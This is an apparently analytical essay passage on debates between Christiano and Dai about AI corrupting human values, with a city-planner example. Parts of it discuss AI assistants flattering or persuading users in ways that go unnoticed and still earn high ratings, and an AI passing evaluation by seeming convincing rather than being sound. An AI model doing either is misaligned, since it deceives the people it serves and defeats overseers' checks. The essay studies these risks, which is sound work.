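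In 2018, he considered value drift a much lower priority than that work. He was more worried that AI would give people access to destructive technologies, or help them build new kinds of AI that existing safety methods didn't cover. He saw both as examples of AI being better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. Moral judgement fits this pattern too. The construction firm can find out within a day whether a message has changed the planner's mind, but it may not learn for decades whether the change was wise.

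Christiano also pointed out that over the past few centuries, new kinds of work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion have changed people's values in ways they never chose. He thought it plausible that these changes had a bigger effect of this sort than AI will, particularly if AI tries to limit its own influence. Dai expected AI to have a far greater effect than any other communications technology, because most conversations between people would eventually pass through it.

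The historical comparison shows that people can live through large, unplanned changes in their values. It is less reassuring about deliberate influence, because teachers in compulsory schooling didn't study each pupil and adjust every sentence to change that pupil's mind.

When Christiano said that no AI could remove the risk of moral error, Dai answered that he only wanted an AI at least as good at moral philosophy as it was at science and persuasion. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano accepted that his approach might instead lead to a world where moral progress falls behind other kinds of progress. But he pointed out that AI might be bad at thousands of other important things, such as negotiating treaties or anticipating problems five years ahead. Dai thought that understanding values and doing philosophy were special because an AI needs them to use its other abilities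 well. If an AI has the wrong goal, being better at planning makes it more harmful.

By 2021, Christiano considered the value that might be lost through bad deliberation comparable in importance to AI alignment, but thought the problem received perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the investment. Dai guessed that humanity would lose well over half of the future's potential value to such mistakes. Christiano guessed a loss of 10% from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. Neither estimate comes from data, but even Christiano's would justify far more work on the problem.

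### Can the problem wait?

Shah thought that researchers who improve safety step by step as AI becomes more capable could leave this problem to the future. Christiano likewise expects a good AI to be careful about irreversible choices. Waiting would protect the planner from the simulated passengers for a while, because the city could keep testing its timetables the old way. But if every neighbouring city used the new method and halved its delays, she would face pressure to decide before she was ready. Dai doubted that people could stay cautious about values while everything else was changing quickly.

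In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) gives another reason not to wait. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and governments understand them and are unlikely to allow an AI into use until they seem solved. Others are so obscure that leaders may allow the AI into use without noticing them. Solving a legible problem can do harm because it brings the AI into use sooner, while the obscure problems remain. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem easy to understand is almost as good as solving it.

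Narrow exploits are fairly easy to recognize. If an overseer approves a ruinous contract because of a photograph of children, journalists can publish the photograph as evidence. Value corruption may go unnoticed because it can leave the customer satisfied and happy to rate the assistant highly. A company that fixed only the exploits could therefore sincerely believe that its overseers were safe and give the assistant more authority.

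One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for obvious problems, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". The commenter also suspected that researchers often neglect obscure problems for good reason, and asked which philosophical questions couldn't wait until people had built a corrigible AI.

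In the discussion that followed, the commenter accepted that waiting is politically risky, because even if philosophers found the right answers, the public might use its control over the AI to replace those answers with wrong ones. The commenter proposed raising living standards everywhere, searching the world for people with philosophical talent and letting them work away from public pressure. To keep them honest, 20 groups could work separately, and the conclusions of one group, chosen at random, would be put into practice 30 years later. Another commenter replied that whoever controls a corrigible AI then becomes the system that needs good values. The plan would protect the philosophers from lobbying, but someone would still have to design the talent test, and their idea of good philosophy would affect every group.

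Waiting also doesn't remove Dai's dilemma, in which an assistant needs the planner's guidance but may corrupt her by asking for it. Suppose it faces 200 choices a year that it can't make alone, and each discussion has a 0.5% chance of changing her values in a way she would have rejected. If it asks about all of them, the chance that at least one discussion corrupts her is about 63%. If it asks about only ten, the chance falls to about 5%, but it has to decide the other 190 alone, and if it gets one in ten of those wrong, it makes 19 mistakes.

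Even an honest question can push her towards an answer. The assistant could describe the simulated passengers as lines of code that record waiting times, or as people who stand in the rain and dread being late. Both descriptions might be accurate, but they could lead her to different decisions.

Predicting what an idealized planner would say avoids exposing the real planner to the question. But the assistant most needs guidance on questions where it has the least evidence for predicting the answer. It could reduce the risk by asking several people who haven't discussed the question, describing it in different ways, and postponing the decision if their answers depend on the wording. That would catch many framing effects, but not a bias that everyone shares.

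### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021, Christiano proposed protecting people's values by "decoupling" deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what to want, learning from others and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, winning elections and fighting wars. People who compete for long enough may adopt whatever beliefs help them win. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt almost any economic or military activity that might give someone an advantage later.

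Christiano would instead have AI systems compete on people's behalf. The planner's AI could negotiate with contractors and protect the city's interests while she and the residents took as long as they needed to decide what kind of city they wanted. The AI would then use the resources it had gathered to help build that city. He imagines that many people would keep living in familiar ways and change themselves slowly enough that they never became disoriented.

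This would remove much of the pressure behind the four threats. The contractor would have fewer chances to reach the planner, and she could spend years thinking about the simulated passengers. But this wouldn't stop her own assistant from flattering her, unless its developers had already solved that problem.

Persuasion is hard to separate because it belongs to both activities. The planner needs to hear from the contractor, who may know things about tunnels that she doesn't, but the contractor also wants to influence her. Christiano suggests that groups could deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. If they stay apart for long, though, one group may become hostile before they meet again. One commenter expected trust to break down so far that small groups could still think well together but couldn't share what they had learned with outsiders.

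Another commenter noted that an AI that acts on its user's intentions makes those intentions worth attacking. New technology would also keep raising questions that the user's intentions didn't clearly answer. The AI would have to ask her, which would draw her into the competition it was supposed to shield her from.

Competition also has benefits. Christiano worries that if people kept their resources regardless of how they reasoned, a community with terrible habits of thought might never have to correct them. Dai went further, suggesting that people may have learned to reason as well as they do partly because societies with better methods conquered others or gave them a reason to imitate those methods. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift like fashions, since people often use their beliefs to show loyalty or intelligence. As an example of how quickly this can happen, he mentioned people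 close to him who had become certain that the 2020 US election was stolen, and whom he couldn't persuade otherwise.

Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding would be both widespread and permanent. He worried mainly that people might use AI to lock in a mistaken view before they could outgrow it. He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, even though this would be paternalistic. Such a rule could help the planner even if nobody knew whether her values were corrupt. If she couldn't order the assistant to permanently treat total travel time as the only goal, she or a successor could still change course.

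### Teaching AI to do philosophy

Dai would like AI to improve people's moral reasoning at least as fast as it gives them new powers. To show why this matters, he imagines a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an AI that is excellent at designing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. The AI does exactly what its users want, and nobody wants nuclear weapons to exist. But if several countries have the AI, they may build the weapons anyway, because each fears that another will.

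Dai compares the problem to a ranking of difficulty in computer science. Near the bottom are problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a timetable that meets a list of requirements. A harder problem might require a plan that works whatever an opponent does. A good moral argument seems closer to the harder kind, because it has to survive every possible objection. Dai fears that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up work on the easier problems, so philosophy would progress more slowly than other fields.

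An assistant that supports reflection could show the planner the best case against her current view, keep a record of why she changed her mind, and warn her when a decision would be hard to reverse. This should help against false arguments and flattery, because she would see opposing arguments and could check how her views had changed. But the assistant would choose which objections to show her and how to present them, so a bias in its philosophy would affect her reflection too.

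Dai's most ambitious remedy is to solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding how people do philosophy well enough to teach an AI to do it. He thinks this may be the only complete solution. In principle, it could deal with all four threats, because the AI could recognize a bad argument even after the planner had accepted it, and could make progress on whether the simulated passengers matter.

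A philosophical method of its own would give an AI a reason to disagree with its user about her values. If the method were right, this would protect her. If it were slightly wrong, the AI might treat her sound objections as symptoms of corruption. People would have to judge the method before relying on it, and they would have the weaknesses it was meant to overcome.

In 2025, Dai still thought that Christiano's attempts to fix the problems Dai had raised probably didn't work. He hoped that future AI advisers might explain these problems to leaders better than he had, but this would require AI that was good at philosophy. In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that philosophical skill depends on general abilities such as precise reasoning and noticing confusion, so improving it may also make AI more powerful. Dai agreed that this was a serious risk. He also worried that making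 an AI seem good at philosophy would be much easier than making it actually good at it. He therefore preferred to pause AI development first and treat improving AI's philosophical ability as part of the backup plan.

Developers can check a proof or run a program, but they would probably have to judge an AI's philosophy partly by whether it convinced them. An AI that had learned to be convincing could pass that test and then advise the planner about the simulated passengers.
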